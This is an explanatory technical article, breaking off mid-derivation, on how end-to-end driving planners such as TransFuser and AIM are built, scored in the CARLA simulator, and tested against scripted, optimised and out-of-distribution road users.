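# How TransFuser, AIM and other end-to-end driving planners handle adversarial and unfamiliar road users

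## How TransFuser and AIM drive, and what counts as an adversarial agent

An end-to-end planner for a self-driving car is a single neural network, trained as a unit, that maps sensor data and a route goal to a planned path or driving commands. The older, modular design uses separate programs to detect other vehicles, predict where they will go, and plan around them. *Multi-Modal Fusion Transformer for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Prakash, Chitta and Geiger, 2021) introduced two end-to-end planners, TransFuser and AIM. TransFuser has since become a common baseline, which other groups run for comparison when they propose a new planner or test.

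Most of these tests take place in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving. The planner controls one car, called the ego vehicle, and the simulator moves everyone else. TransFuser and AIM both learned to drive by copying an expert driving program in simulated traffic. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) describes CARLA's background vehicles as naïve in their behaviour and limited in their variety. It is much less clear what a planner trained in such traffic does when another car runs a red light, swerves into its lane or looks like nothing in the training data. The answer depends on the planner's inputs, its training examples and what a given study means by "adversarial", a word researchers in this field use in several different senses.

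### From a camera image to a steering command

AIM, the simpler planner, is a camera-only baseline that Prakash and colleagues built for TransFuser. Its name stands for auto-regressive image-based waypoint prediction. It takes a single image from a forward-facing camera with a 100° field of view, cropped to 256 × 256 pixels. A ResNet-34, a standard image-recognition network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, reduces the image to 512 numbers. A few smaller layers then reduce these to 64, which contain all the information the planner has about a crossing car or a pedestrian.

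Next comes a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that carries an internal state from step to step. The 64 numbers set its initial state. At each step the GRU receives the position reached so far, which starts at (0, 0), and the target point, a sparse route coordinate that can lie hundreds of metres away. It outputs a displacement $\delta\mathbf{w}_t$, and the next waypoint follows by addition:

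$$\mathbf{w}_t = \mathbf{w}_{t-1} + \delta\mathbf{w}_t, \qquad t = 1, \dots, 4$$

The result is four waypoints, future positions of the ego vehicle on a top-down plane with the car at the origin.

Two PID controllers (feedback rules that steadily correct the gap between a desired value and the actual one) turn the waypoints into commands. One sets throttle and brake from the spacing between waypoints, and the other sets the steering from their direction. The car drives fast when the waypoints are widely spaced, slows when they are close together, and stops when all four are on one spot. AIM has no separate collision check, so if another car runs a red light, AIM brakes only if the waypoints bunch up soon enough.

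Training pushes the waypoints towards those of the expert. The loss is the L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences in each coordinate:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{4} \left\lVert \mathbf{w}_t - \mathbf{w}_t^{gt} \right\rVert_1$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_t^{gt}$ is the position that the expert reached at step $t$. Suppose a car cuts across an intersection and the expert brakes, so that its waypoints lie 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5 metres ahead, while the network predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres. The loss is 1 + 2.5 + 4.5 + 6.5 = 14.5. If the waypoints are swapped, so that the expert drives through an empty intersection while the network hesitates, the loss is still 14.5, even though the first error causes a crash and the second a delay of a few seconds. The network learns to avoid collisions only from the expert's example.

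AIM also uses input from a single moment. Prakash and colleagues left out earlier frames because previous imitation-learning studies had found that a history of observations may not improve driving. As a result, the input image shows where a crossing car is but gives only indirect clues to its speed.

### What TransFuser adds

TransFuser keeps AIM's waypoint network and loss but changes the input to that network. It adds a LiDAR to the camera, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. Prakash and colleagues take the laser points up to 32 metres ahead and 16 metres to each side, sort them into 12.5-centimetre cells, and count the points above ground level separately from those at or below it. This produces a top-down grid of 256 × 256 cells with two channels, which a second image network (a ResNet-18) processes alongside the camera image.

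The motivating example for TransFuser was an intersection where the traffic light appears only in the camera image and the cars coming from the left appear only in the laser scan. Earlier fusion methods combined image and laser features that project onto the same location, which helps locate a single car but does little to connect a car on the left with a light on the far side of the road.

TransFuser makes the connection with attention, the mechanism at the core of transformer networks. It cuts each of the two feature maps into an 8 × 8 arrangement of patches, or tokens, which makes 128 tokens in all. Learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value, stacked in the matrices $\mathbf{Q}$, $\mathbf{K}$ and $\mathbf{V}$, and the network computes

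$$\mathbf{A} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{K}^{T}}{\sqrt{D_k}}\right)\mathbf{V}$$

where $D_k$ is the length of a key. The product $\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{K}^{T}$ scores how well each query matches each key, the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and each token then collects a weighted mixture of all the values. The distance between two patches places no limit on the weight between them, so a patch with a red light can alter the features of a laser cell that holds an approaching car. The network adds the mixed features back into both streams and repeats the exchange at four resolutions. At the end it averages each stream into 512 numbers, adds the two lists together and passes the sum to the same kind of GRU as in AIM. The ego vehicle's own speed enters as an extra input during fusion.

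Some evidence suggests that the two streams exchange information. In 1,000 frames from intersections, Prakash and colleagues found that 62.75% of the image tokens they examined had all five of their largest attention weights on LiDAR tokens, and 78.45% of the LiDAR tokens had all five on image tokens. These figures reveal little about whether the waypoints then respond correctly to a dangerous car, which only driving tests can settle.

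AIM-BEV, a relative of AIM, uses no sensor data. Hanselmann and colleagues instead give it a bird's-eye-view grid that the simulator draws without error. The grid has 192 × 192 cells at five cells per metre, so it covers about 38 by 38 metres, with one channel each for road, lanes and other road users. A GRU again predicts four waypoints from the encoded grid and the target point. Because the grid contains no detection errors, a collision in a solvable scenario suggests a planning failure. With TransFuser, the same collision could equally result from the network failing to detect a car.

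### Copying an expert with privileged information

Both planners learn by imitating a privileged expert, a driving program that reads the simulator's true state instead of sensors. The expert drives many routes while the simulator records what the ego vehicle's cameras and LiDAR would pick up. Each training example pairs one sensor recording with the positions the expert reached next. For the journal version of *TransFuser*, Chitta, Prakash and colleagues (2022) recorded 228,000 frames at two per second, or about 32 hours of driving.

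Their expert is a set of hand-written rules. It finds a path with A\*, a route-search algorithm, and steers along it. It drives at 4 metres per second on ordinary roads and 3 in intersections, and stops whenever it predicts an infraction such as a collision. To make that prediction, it simulates every vehicle's motion in steps of 50 milliseconds, using a simple geometric model of how a car turns and accelerates. It looks four seconds ahead in intersections and one second ahead elsewhere, and checks whether the outline of the ego vehicle would overlap with anyone else's if it did not brake.

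The expert forecasts other vehicles by assuming that each will hold its current steering and throttle. This works for a car that runs a red light in a straight line, but less well for one that drives normally and swerves at the last moment, because the expert can't forecast the swerve until it has begun. PDM-Lite, the later rule-based expert behind the 2024 TransFuser model, handles all 38 scenario types of CARLA's newer test suite and drives at up to 72 km/h. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) reports that it still forecasts two seconds ahead by assuming that everyone's controls stay constant. The training data from such an expert therefore shows timely braking for predictable threats and late braking for unpredictable ones.

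A planner that learns by copying recorded driving can be tested in open loop or closed loop. In an open-loop test, researchers compare the planner's intended paths with recorded ones but never carry them out. The training loss above is a measure of this kind. In a closed-loop test, the planner's commands move the car, so the next image comes from the new position and an early mistake affects everything after it. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) note in *LEAD* that strong open-loop prediction does not necessarily translate into robust closed-loop control. An intersection illustrates the reason. An open-loop test shows the planner a crossing car from the position and speed that the recorded driver had chosen. When the planner is driving, it might arrive faster and half a metre further left, in a situation that no recording contains.

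So closed-loop results deserve far more weight for this question, and most of them come from CARLA. The usual summary figure is the driving score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with each infraction. Some tests use real camera recordings instead, including NAVSIM, which scores four-second plans for collisions, progress and comfort. Nguyen and colleagues class NAVSIM as open-loop and say that closed-loop benefits in the real world have yet to be demonstrated.

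### Which TransFuser a study has tested

The name TransFuser covers several models that differ greatly in performance. The maintainers' version history, *History of the TransFuser Family*, lists six numbered versions and one hybrid, and describes the final 2022 models as roughly four times better on CARLA's public leaderboard than the 2021 original. A collision rate for "TransFuser" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the version.

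The 2021 model is version 1. Version 2, from a master's thesis of the same year, kept the architecture and improved through a better expert and additional training tasks. Version 3 is the 2022 journal model of Chitta and colleagues. It uses three cameras to widen the view to 132° and marks the target point in the LiDAR grid. Its network learns to predict depth, object classes, a road map and the outlines of other vehicles as well as waypoints. Some of its behaviour comes from hand-written rules. If the car has stood still for 55 seconds, the controller makes it creep forward at 4 metres per second for 1.5 seconds, unless the LiDAR registers something in a small rectangle directly ahead. Imitation-trained planners need such a rule because a stationary car in the training data nearly always stays stationary at the next moment. Chitta and colleagues also released Latent TransFuser, a camera-only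 variant that replaces the LiDAR data with a fixed pattern of coordinates.

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) made a more basic change by separating where to drive from how fast, which waypoints combine. When a cyclist may or may not cut in, the expert would either stop or keep going, but a network that outputs a single set of waypoints produces something in between. Jaeger and colleagues found that this unintended compromise slows the car down and sometimes prevents a crash. Their model, TransFuser++, predicts a path as points at fixed distances and assigns probabilities to four target speeds, from zero to 29 km/h. The controller then drives at the probability-weighted average, so an even split between stopping and 29 km/h gives 14.5 km/h. On 16 routes in two towns absent from the training data, using this average led to 0.83 collisions with vehicles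 per kilometre, against 1.25 when the controller used the most probable speed. A good part of this planner's ability to avoid other cars thus comes from slowing down when its speed prediction is uncertain.

The version history lists two models as TransFuser++. Version 4 is this 2023 model. Version 5, which Nguyen and colleagues call TFv5, is the model that Zimmerlin and colleagues adapted in 2024 to PDM-Lite and its higher speeds. The baseline that NAVSIM's makers call "TransFuser" is a mixture of versions 3 and 4, and the history numbers it 3.5. Nguyen and colleagues named their own model TFv6. They removed the GRU and supplied three target points instead of one, chiefly to stop the planner from steering at the target point regardless of what was in the way.

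| Model | Described by | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (2021) | Prakash and colleagues | one front camera image; one target point | 4 waypoints |
| AIM-BEV (2022) | Hanselmann and colleagues | true bird's-eye-view grid; one target point | 4 waypoints |
| TransFuser, v1 (2021) | Prakash and colleagues | one front camera image; LiDAR ahead; own speed; one target point | 4 waypoints |
| TransFuser, v3 (2022) | Chitta and colleagues | three cameras (132°); LiDAR ahead; one target point | 4 waypoints |
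| TransFuser++, v4 (2023) | Jaeger and colleagues | one camera; LiDAR all round; one target point | path points; 4 speed classes |
| TransFuser++, v5 or TFv5 (2024) | Zimmerlin and colleagues | one camera (110°); LiDAR; one target point | 10 path points, 1 m apart; 8 speed classes |
| TFv6 (2025) | Nguyen and colleagues | cameras (140° in the best set-up); LiDAR; radar; three target points | driving plan, without a GRU |

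It is good practice to state the exact checkpoint (the saved set of trained weights) that a study tested. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) specifies TFv6 with the larger RegNetY-032 image network, one wide camera, LiDAR and radar. It also specifies the "TF++" that comes with Fail2Drive, a CARLA test framework. In other studies, readers have to work out which model was tested. Hanselmann and colleagues tested "TransFuser" with a single 256 × 256 camera image and a two-channel LiDAR grid, which matches version 1. Its maintainers now consider that version quite weak.

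### Four different troubles at one intersection

The ego vehicle approaches an intersection on a green light. Its target point is on the far side, and its waypoints should run straight across. Tests of "adversarial" or "unfamiliar" conditions can change this scene in at least four ways, and a failure means something different in each.

A test author can script a car to come from the left and run the red light. CARLA offers scenarios like this, and Chitta and colleagues used seven of them, derived from a catalogue of typical pre-crash situations by NHTSA, the American road-safety agency. The script starts at a fixed place on the route and does not depend on which planner is driving. Such an event is dangerous but not necessarily unfamiliar to the planner. Zimmerlin and colleagues collected training data on 50 routes for each scenario type, so their model had seen the expert handle the same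 kinds of situations that appear in CARLA's tests. The literature also uses "adversarial" loosely. Prakash and colleagues include unprotected turns and avoiding obstacles among their "adversarial scenarios", though no road user breaks any rule in them.

An optimised car is a more targeted threat. Hanselmann and colleagues start with ordinary traffic and let the planner drive through it in simulation. They then use gradients (the direction in which a small change helps most) to adjust the steering and acceleration of the other cars so that one of them comes closer to the ego vehicle. They repeat this process until a collision occurs. The ego vehicle can react in every round, and the next adjustment takes its reaction into account, so the final path is specific to that planner. A car that hits AIM-BEV in the middle of the intersection may pass behind TransFuser without hitting it.

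No driver could have avoided some of these collisions, so it matters whether a scenario is solvable, which in practice means that a privileged expert can avoid the collision. The search also targets rare events. Hanselmann and colleagues acknowledge that not all of their scenarios are likely to occur frequently in daily traffic, so a high collision rate here does not estimate how often the planner would crash on an ordinary drive.

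Unlike the hostile car, a horse-drawn carriage standing in the ego vehicle's lane just before the intersection has not been positioned to cause a crash, and a human driver would stop behind it. If the training data contain no carriages, however, it is an out-of-distribution agent, and the planner may drive into it because its features resemble nothing that the expert ever braked for. Whether this can happen depends on the planner's input. AIM-BEV receives each road user as the outline of a box, so a carriage and a van of the same size are identical to it, and only unusual positions or movements can be unfamiliar. A planner with a camera is also exposed to unusual appearance. An agent can be both adversarial and out-of-distribution, since an optimised car of a common model may move in a way that no car in the training data did.

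Finally, someone can tamper with what the camera sees while the traffic stays normal, a problem studied in a separate line of research closer to computer security. *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) blurred and distorted the camera images that reached TransFuser and another CARLA planner, InterFuser, or added false objects to them, and left the other sensors alone. Driving scores fell by up to 99% on a single route of 1,130 metres. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) placed misleading printed patterns in the simulated surroundings of three other CARLA planners, NEAT, TCP and Rails, and found that controllers and GPS-based rules sometimes overrode the network's wrong outputs. TransFuser appears only in that paper's survey of existing systems. These attacks expose real weaknesses, but they don't test how a planner handles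 dangerous traffic. A planner that withstood all of them could still hit a red-light runner it had correctly detected. In the attacked version of the intersection example, no car runs the light, and the planner fails because it perceives the road incorrectly.

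## Results on scripted test routes

Most headline figures for the TransFuser family come from scripted routes, where dangerous events happen at fixed places: another car runs a red light, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle, or roadworks close the lane. These figures should be interpreted with care because the usual scoring formula combines several kinds of fault and, on long routes, can give a planner a higher score for driving less.

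### How CARLA scores a run

CARLA's maintainers run a public competition, the Leaderboard, and other CARLA tests borrow its formula. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* give the exact formula for the driving score on route $i$:

$$DS_i = R_i P_i, \qquad P_i = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_{ij}}$$

Here $R_i$ is route completion in per cent. The infraction score, $P_i$, starts at 1, and each of the $n_{ij}$ infractions of type $j$ multiplies it by a factor $p_j$. The overall driving score is the mean over all routes. In March 2025 CARLA moved its competition to version 2.1, which adds coefficients instead of multiplying factors, but the published results for TFv5 and TFv6 use version 2.0.

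| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Staying stuck in a blocking event for 4 minutes | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Driving much slower than nearby traffic | as low as 0.70 | up to 0.40 |
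| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* list the same penalty factors as version 2.0 for collisions, red lights and stop signs, but no penalty for slow driving. In all three versions, a run ends early if the car strays more than 30 metres from its route or does nothing for 180 seconds.

A car that covers half a route without a fault and then stops scores 50 × 1 = 50. A car that covers the whole route but hits two other vehicles scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 36. The first car scores higher, although it was never tested on the second half of the route.

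Zimmerlin and colleagues worked out when a planner gains by stopping on purpose. Let $I$ be the factor by which the infraction score shrinks per kilometre, on average. After a fraction $x$ of a route that is $L$ kilometres long, the expected score is roughly

$$DS(x) \approx 100\,x\,I^{\,xL}$$

The expected driving score rises at first and then falls as the car drives farther. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $1/\ln(1/I)$ kilometres from the start, however long the route is. For TFv5, the estimated $I$ on long routes was 0.43, so the best place to stop was after 1.18 kilometres. Stopping the car after 1.5 kilometres, to be safe, raised its driving score on CARLA's Town13 map from 1.08 to 3.73 with no change to the network. If hitting vehicles were a planner's only fault, the same formula implies that stopping early would improve the score once the expected number of such collisions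 over the full route reached about two.

Other teams had evidently noticed. Among the 2024 competition entries that Zimmerlin and colleagues compare, none completed more than 18.1% of the secret test routes, and they infer that every good entry stopped early, by design or otherwise. CARLA gives this behaviour as its reason for changing the formula. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* set the infraction score to

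$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j\, n_{ij}}$$

where $c_j$ is the coefficient in the right-hand column. The second car now gets 100 / (1 + 2 × 0.70) = 41.7, still less than the first car's 50. But a planner that commits infractions at a steady rate now always gains, on average, by driving on. Scores under the new formula run higher overall, so CARLA advises against comparing them with version 2.0.

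Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, the normalised driving score. It multiplies route completion by the per-kilometre factor $I$ instead of the accumulated penalty, so the penalty depends on how often a planner commits infractions, not on how far it has driven. To keep scores in a similar range to the old ones, they also multiply every factor by 0.2, which makes a vehicle collision count as 0.12. Two vehicle collisions on a 10-kilometre route are 0.2 per kilometre, so $I$ is 0.12 to the power 0.2, or 0.65. The second car therefore scores 65 and now beats the first car, which still scores 50.

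Two simpler measures avoid the formula. The collision rate is the share of runs with a collision. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completes without an infraction, that is, with a driving score of 100. Even for these measures, the rules differ between tests. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes two protocols for Bench2Drive, a widely used set of short routes. One lowers the driving score for slow driving, as CARLA does. The other, which most recent papers use, reports speed separately and relaxes the time limit, so the same model gets a higher driving score. According to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the separate speed figure compares the car with surrounding traffic at 20 checkpoints along each route. Under that protocol, a planner can creep through a dangerous intersection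 without lowering its driving score, provided it finishes the route in time.

### The 2022 baseline at Town10's intersections

Hanselmann and colleagues made an early comparison of TransFuser with a planner related to AIM. They chose 82 routes of 80 to 100 metres, each through an intersection in Town10, the CARLA map where planners had the most trouble in preliminary tests. They placed a vehicle at every spot where the simulator allows one, and on each route a script sent several vehicles into the intersection from different directions at once. Each planner drove every route three times, for a total of 246 runs.

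| Driver | Collision rate | Route completion | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser (version 1) | 17.48% | 93.68 | 80.03 |
| AIM-BEV | 17.48% | 93.86 | 86.74 |
| Privileged expert | 3.66% | 94.89 | 92.81 |

TransFuser and AIM-BEV each collided in 43 of 246 runs. The expert collided on 3 of the 82 routes each time it drove them. Since AIM-BEV plans from an error-free grid, its 43 collisions are planning errors. We can't tell from these numbers how many of TransFuser's collisions are also planning errors, because the two planners may have crashed on different routes.

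AIM-BEV's driving score is almost 7 points higher than TransFuser's, even though both planners collided equally often and got equally far. The gap must come from red-light violations, lane departures, or runs in which TransFuser hit more than one thing. The higher score does not show that AIM-BEV was better at avoiding other cars at these intersections, because the collision rates were the same.

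Dense traffic also affected the results. On a second set of routes, which were up to 3 kilometres long and had fewer vehicles, TransFuser's collision rate was 11.90% and the expert's was zero. All of these results are for networks from 2021 and 2022 and are a poor guide to how later models behave.

### Where TFv5 and TFv6 stand

Three newer tests use the larger catalogue of events from CARLA's version 2.0. The shortest, introduced in *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024), has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous event. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of 1 to 2 kilometres, each with 5 to 21 events of seven types. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, made it by converting the older Longest6 test. They warn that results on the two are not comparable, because background traffic in the new version drives at up to 80 km/h, two to three times faster than before.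 The Town13 validation test has 20 routes that average 12.39 kilometres and contain about 100 events each. It is the only one of the three that forbids training on the map used for the test.

Nguyen and colleagues ran both recent TransFuser models on all three. The table gives results for their best version of TFv6, with means and standard deviations over three training runs of each network where they report them.

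| Driver | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate | Longest6 v2 driving score | Town13 normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFv5 | 83.5 ± 0.3 | 67.3% ± 1.0 | 23 ± 4 | 2.12 |
| TFv6 | 95.2 ± 0.3 | 86.8% ± 0.7 | 62 ± 1 | 4.04 |
| PDM-Lite (privileged expert) | 97.0 | 92.3% | 73 | 58.50 |

On Bench2Drive, TFv6 nearly matches the expert on driving score but has a clearly lower success rate. This seems to be because the driving score is an average that includes partial credit for failed routes. TFv6 failed on 13.2% of routes, about 29 of the 220, yet its mean score was only 4.8 points short of 100. The average failed route therefore scored about 64, close to the 60 that a car gets for finishing a route after hitting one vehicle. A planner that has one serious accident on each failed route and still finishes would produce roughly these figures. Nguyen and colleagues instead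 attribute the difference to the short routes, arguing that an infraction near the end has little effect because the car has already completed most of the route. That does not follow from the formula, which multiplies the whole route's score by 0.60 for a vehicle collision wherever the collision happens.

The choice of measure even changes the ranking of the experts. On Bench2Drive, the modified expert that taught TFv6 has a lower driving score than PDM-Lite (96.8 against 97.0) but a higher success rate (96.6% against 92.3%). Success rate is more informative about collisions, although it also counts running a red light with no other car in sight as a failure.

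Planners that score similarly on short routes can score very differently on longer ones. HiP-AD, a camera-only planner from another group, scored 86.8 on Bench2Drive, slightly above TFv5, but only 7 on Longest6 v2, where TFv5 scored 23. Route length may not be the only reason, because HiP-AD's training data particularly suited Bench2Drive. TFv6 scored 62 on Longest6 v2, the same as Jaeger and colleagues measured for PlanT, an imitation planner that receives the exact outline of every vehicle. PlanT learned from PDM-Lite and TFv6 from the modified expert, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using sensors instead of perfect information. It still suggests that perception is no longer the obvious bottleneck on these routes. But the choice of sensors still matters. With a smaller image network, adding LiDAR to the cameras raised TFv6's success rate on Bench2Drive from 79.5% to 85.6%.

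The Town13 scores are very low partly because the routes are long. A planner that gets through most single events, but not all, has almost no chance of driving 12 kilometres without an infraction. Zimmerlin and colleagues also split Town13's routes into 400 short ones with a single event each. A version of TFv5 that had never trained on the map scored 85 on these, against 1.08 for TFv5 on the full-length routes. The expert's infraction score was 0.99 on the short routes. Multiplying 0.99 by itself a hundred times gives 0.37, close to the 0.44 they measured for the expert on the full-length routes.

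On the normalised score, which corrects for length, TFv6 gets only 4.04, against the expert's 58.50. (Zimmerlin and colleagues measured 61.55 for the same expert, so such figures vary somewhat between studies.) TFv6 completed less of the routes than TFv5, 39.7% against 50.2%, but with far fewer penalties. Some of that apparent caution comes from runs that ended early. Multiplying TFv6's average completion by its average per-kilometre factor would give 8.7, about twice the reported score, which means that its clean runs tended to be the ones that didn't get far. When Nguyen and colleagues included Town13 in the training data, the score rose to 14.65. Unfamiliar streets therefore lowered the planner's score considerably, but it remained far behind the expert even on familiar ones.

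Results newer than TFv6 are incomplete. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) adds a collision-aware module to TransFuser++ and reports a driving score of 86.97 and a success rate of 71.97% on Bench2Drive. In June 2026, a public Bench2Drive ranking listed AlignDrive first with 89.07 and TransFuser++ lower with 84.21. Both 86.97 and 89.07 are below the score Nguyen and colleagues report for TFv6, but the ranking omits TFv6, so it doesn't show which planner is ahead.

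### What the failures look like

Bench2Drive sorts its routes into five groups, and Zimmerlin and colleagues report TFv5's success rate for each. It was 83% for emergency braking and 82% for traffic signs, but 59% for merging, 58% for overtaking and 40% for giving way. PDM-Lite scored at least 89% in every group. TFv5 therefore did worst where the right action depends on what another driver is about to do, and better when an obstacle suddenly appeared straight ahead.

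Their descriptions of single runs fit this pattern in part. In one, TFv5 waits at a red light to turn left. When the light turns green, it accelerates and turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle without reacting to it. After the crash it returns to its lane and completes the route, which earns 60 points under the formula. In another, roadworks block the lane and the car has to pass them in the oncoming lane. TFv5 correctly waits for a gap and pulls out. Once the cones have left the camera image, it stays in the wrong lane and often crashes head-on, although the LiDAR still registers the cones.

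TFv5 struggles with pedestrians at night. On one route, a pedestrian is standing in the road as the car finishes a turn, almost invisible until the headlights reach them a few frames before impact. The expert doesn't rely on sensors, so it would already have braked. Better planning would not fix TFv5's trouble with emergency vehicles approaching from behind, because it has no rear camera and can't tell an ambulance from any other car by lidar alone.

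### How much the scores vary by chance

Training the same network twice on the same data from different random starting points produces somewhat different planners, and each planner's score also varies when it drives the same routes again. Hanselmann and colleagues repeated the drives with a single trained TransFuser, so their spread leaves out differences between trainings. Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks and drove each once, so their spread combines both kinds of variation. For *CaRL*, Jaeger and colleagues generally trained five networks and drove each three times.

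On Bench2Drive, the spread in scores is small compared with the gap between TFv5 and TFv6, but it is much larger on longer routes. On Longest6 v2, TFv5's driving score has a mean of 23 and a standard deviation of 4, and a version of TFv6 with cameras and LiDAR but no radar scored 52 ± 7. Differences of a few points between sensor set-ups on that test therefore mean very little. In the 2024 competition, Zimmerlin and colleagues saw scores for identical planners differ by more than 1 point between submissions, while the best published score they list was 6.9 and their own was 5.6.

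These standard deviations also leave out variation from the choice of routes. If Bench2Drive's 220 routes were a random sample of similar routes, the success rate of 86.8% would have a standard error of about 2.3 points from that choice alone, three times the spread between training runs. TFv6 would still be well ahead of TFv5, but the size of its gap to the expert would be less certain.

### What a fixed script leaves untested

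TFv5 and TFv6 trained on expert demonstrations of the types of event in these tests, and for Bench2Drive and Longest6 v2 they also trained in the same towns. On Town13, only the streets are new, so a drop in score there is evidence of how the planners handle unfamiliar places, but only weak evidence of how they handle unfamiliar road users. Fail2Drive tests the latter more directly by changing one feature of a known scene at a time.

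Jaeger and colleagues point out that the expert, PDM-Lite, also knows which type of event is coming and with what settings, and that it solves some events with rules written only for that type. They consider this an unrealistic way to handle rare situations in general. The expert's 97.0 on Bench2Drive therefore shows that a driver who knows the events in advance can avoid nearly all the collisions, but not that a careful driver without this knowledge could.

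Another weakness of the scoring is that CARLA counts being hit from behind as the ego vehicle's fault. Jaeger and colleagues found that such collisions, in events where another car runs a red light, were one of the two main ways their own planner failed. A planner that brakes in time for the red-light runner and is then hit by the car behind receives the same penalty factor of 0.60 as one that drives into the runner's side. The formula also ignores impact speed, so a scrape while parking gets the same penalty as a crash at 70 km/h.

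Because the script does not adapt to the planner, results also depend partly on luck with timing. A planner that reaches the intersection a second late may arrive after the dangerous car has gone, and it gets credit for avoiding a collision without having reacted to the car. Another planner may pass every scripted event and still have a weakness that none of them tests, because the people who wrote the events did not know to look for it.

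## Results when traffic is optimised to cause a collision

Researchers can have a computer search for a dangerous path for the other cars instead of scripting them, repeating the drive with small changes until one particular planner crashes. The collision rate is then the share of starting scenes for which the search found at least one crash, often after dozens of attempts, whereas TransFuser's 17.48% on the scripted Town10 routes is the share of drives that ended in a crash. A planner with a rate of 80% in an optimised test might still drive safely through most versions of the same scenes.

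### The search problem

The search starts from an ordinary scene in which the ego vehicle completes its route without a collision. Only the steering and acceleration of the other cars can be changed. The search succeeds if one of these cars collides with the ego vehicle while all of them stay on the road and avoid each other.

Suppose the ego vehicle is 16 metres from the point where its path crosses another car's path. The other car is 20 metres from that point, and both travel at 8 metres per second. The ego vehicle gets there after 2 seconds, when the other car still has 4 metres to go, so they miss. If the other car accelerates at $a$ metres per second squared, the distance it covers in those 2 seconds is

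$$8 \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a \times 2^2 = 16 + 2a$$

Setting this equal to 20 gives $a = 2$, about what a driver might use when hurrying to clear an intersection.

This assumes that the ego vehicle keeps its speed. If its planner reacts to the faster car by braking gently, at 1 m/s², it arrives after 2.34 seconds, when the other car is already about 4 metres past the crossing point. To hit the slower ego vehicle, the other car would have needed to accelerate at only 0.46 m/s². But the planner might react differently to that lower acceleration, so the search has to repeat the drive after every change.

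A real search involves many more numbers. In Hanselmann and colleagues' experiments, a scene lasts 20 seconds and has 80 steps, and each adversarial agent needs one steering value and one acceleration value per step. A scene with four agents therefore needs 640 values.

### How KING finds a collision

KING, the method Hanselmann and colleagues used against AIM-BEV and TransFuser, replaces CARLA's physics with a kinematic bicycle model. This model treats a car as one front wheel that steers and one rear wheel that doesn't, so the car cannot slide sideways or turn on the spot. If $\mathbf{s}_t$ holds the position, heading and speed of every car at step $t$, and $\mathbf{a}_t$ holds their steering and throttle, the model $\kappa$ gives the next state:

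$$\mathbf{s}_{t+1} = \kappa(\mathbf{s}_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$$

In each round of the search, the planner drives the whole scene in closed loop. At every step, a renderer turns the current state into the planner's input, which is a bird's-eye-view grid for AIM-BEV, and a camera image and LiDAR scan from CARLA's graphics engine for TransFuser. The planner outputs its commands, the adversarial agents carry out theirs, and the bicycle model moves the ego vehicle and the agents. A collision with the ego vehicle ends the search successfully. A round fails if an adversarial agent leaves the road or hits another adversarial agent.

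After each round, KING calculates a cost and changes the agents' actions to reduce it:

$$\mathcal{C} = \phi_{col}^{ego} + \lambda\,\phi_{col}^{adv} + \gamma\,\phi_{dev}^{adv}$$

The first term draws an adversarial agent towards the ego vehicle:

$$\phi_{col}^{ego} = \min_{1 \le i \le N} \bar{d}_i, \qquad \bar{d}_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t} d(\mathbf{s}_t^i, \mathbf{s}_t^0)$$

Here $\bar{d}_i$ is agent $i$'s average distance from the ego vehicle, and $d$ is the shortest distance between the outlines of two cars. Index 0 is the ego vehicle, $N$ is the number of adversarial agents and $T$ is the number of steps. The minimum selects the agent closest on average over the whole drive, so that the others don't all leave their routes to chase the ego vehicle.

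The second term keeps the adversarial agents apart:

$$\phi_{col}^{adv} = -\min\left(\min_{i \neq j,\; t} d(\mathbf{s}_t^i, \mathbf{s}_t^j),\; \tau\right)$$

It affects only the closest pair, and only while the gap between them is smaller than $\tau$, which is 1.25 metres. The third term penalises leaving the road:

$$\phi_{dev}^{adv} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=0}^{T} g(\mathbf{s}_t^i, \mathcal{M})$$

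The function $g$ compares the four corners of each car with the map $\mathcal{M}$ and becomes large when a corner comes within about half a metre of ground where cars can't drive. *Supplementary Material for KING*, by Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, gives these settings and the weights for four adversarial agents, $\lambda = 3$ and $\gamma = 20$. With all three terms, the search found collisions in 78.75% of the four-agent scenes. The rate fell to 60% with the first term alone, because a crash counts only if the agents obey the restrictions.

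KING reduces the cost by following its gradient, which requires knowing how a small change in one action alters the distance between the cars later on. Let $D_t$ be the distance between the ego vehicle and agent $i$ at step $t$, and let $\mathbf{a}_k^i$ be an action this agent takes at an earlier step $k$. By the chain rule,

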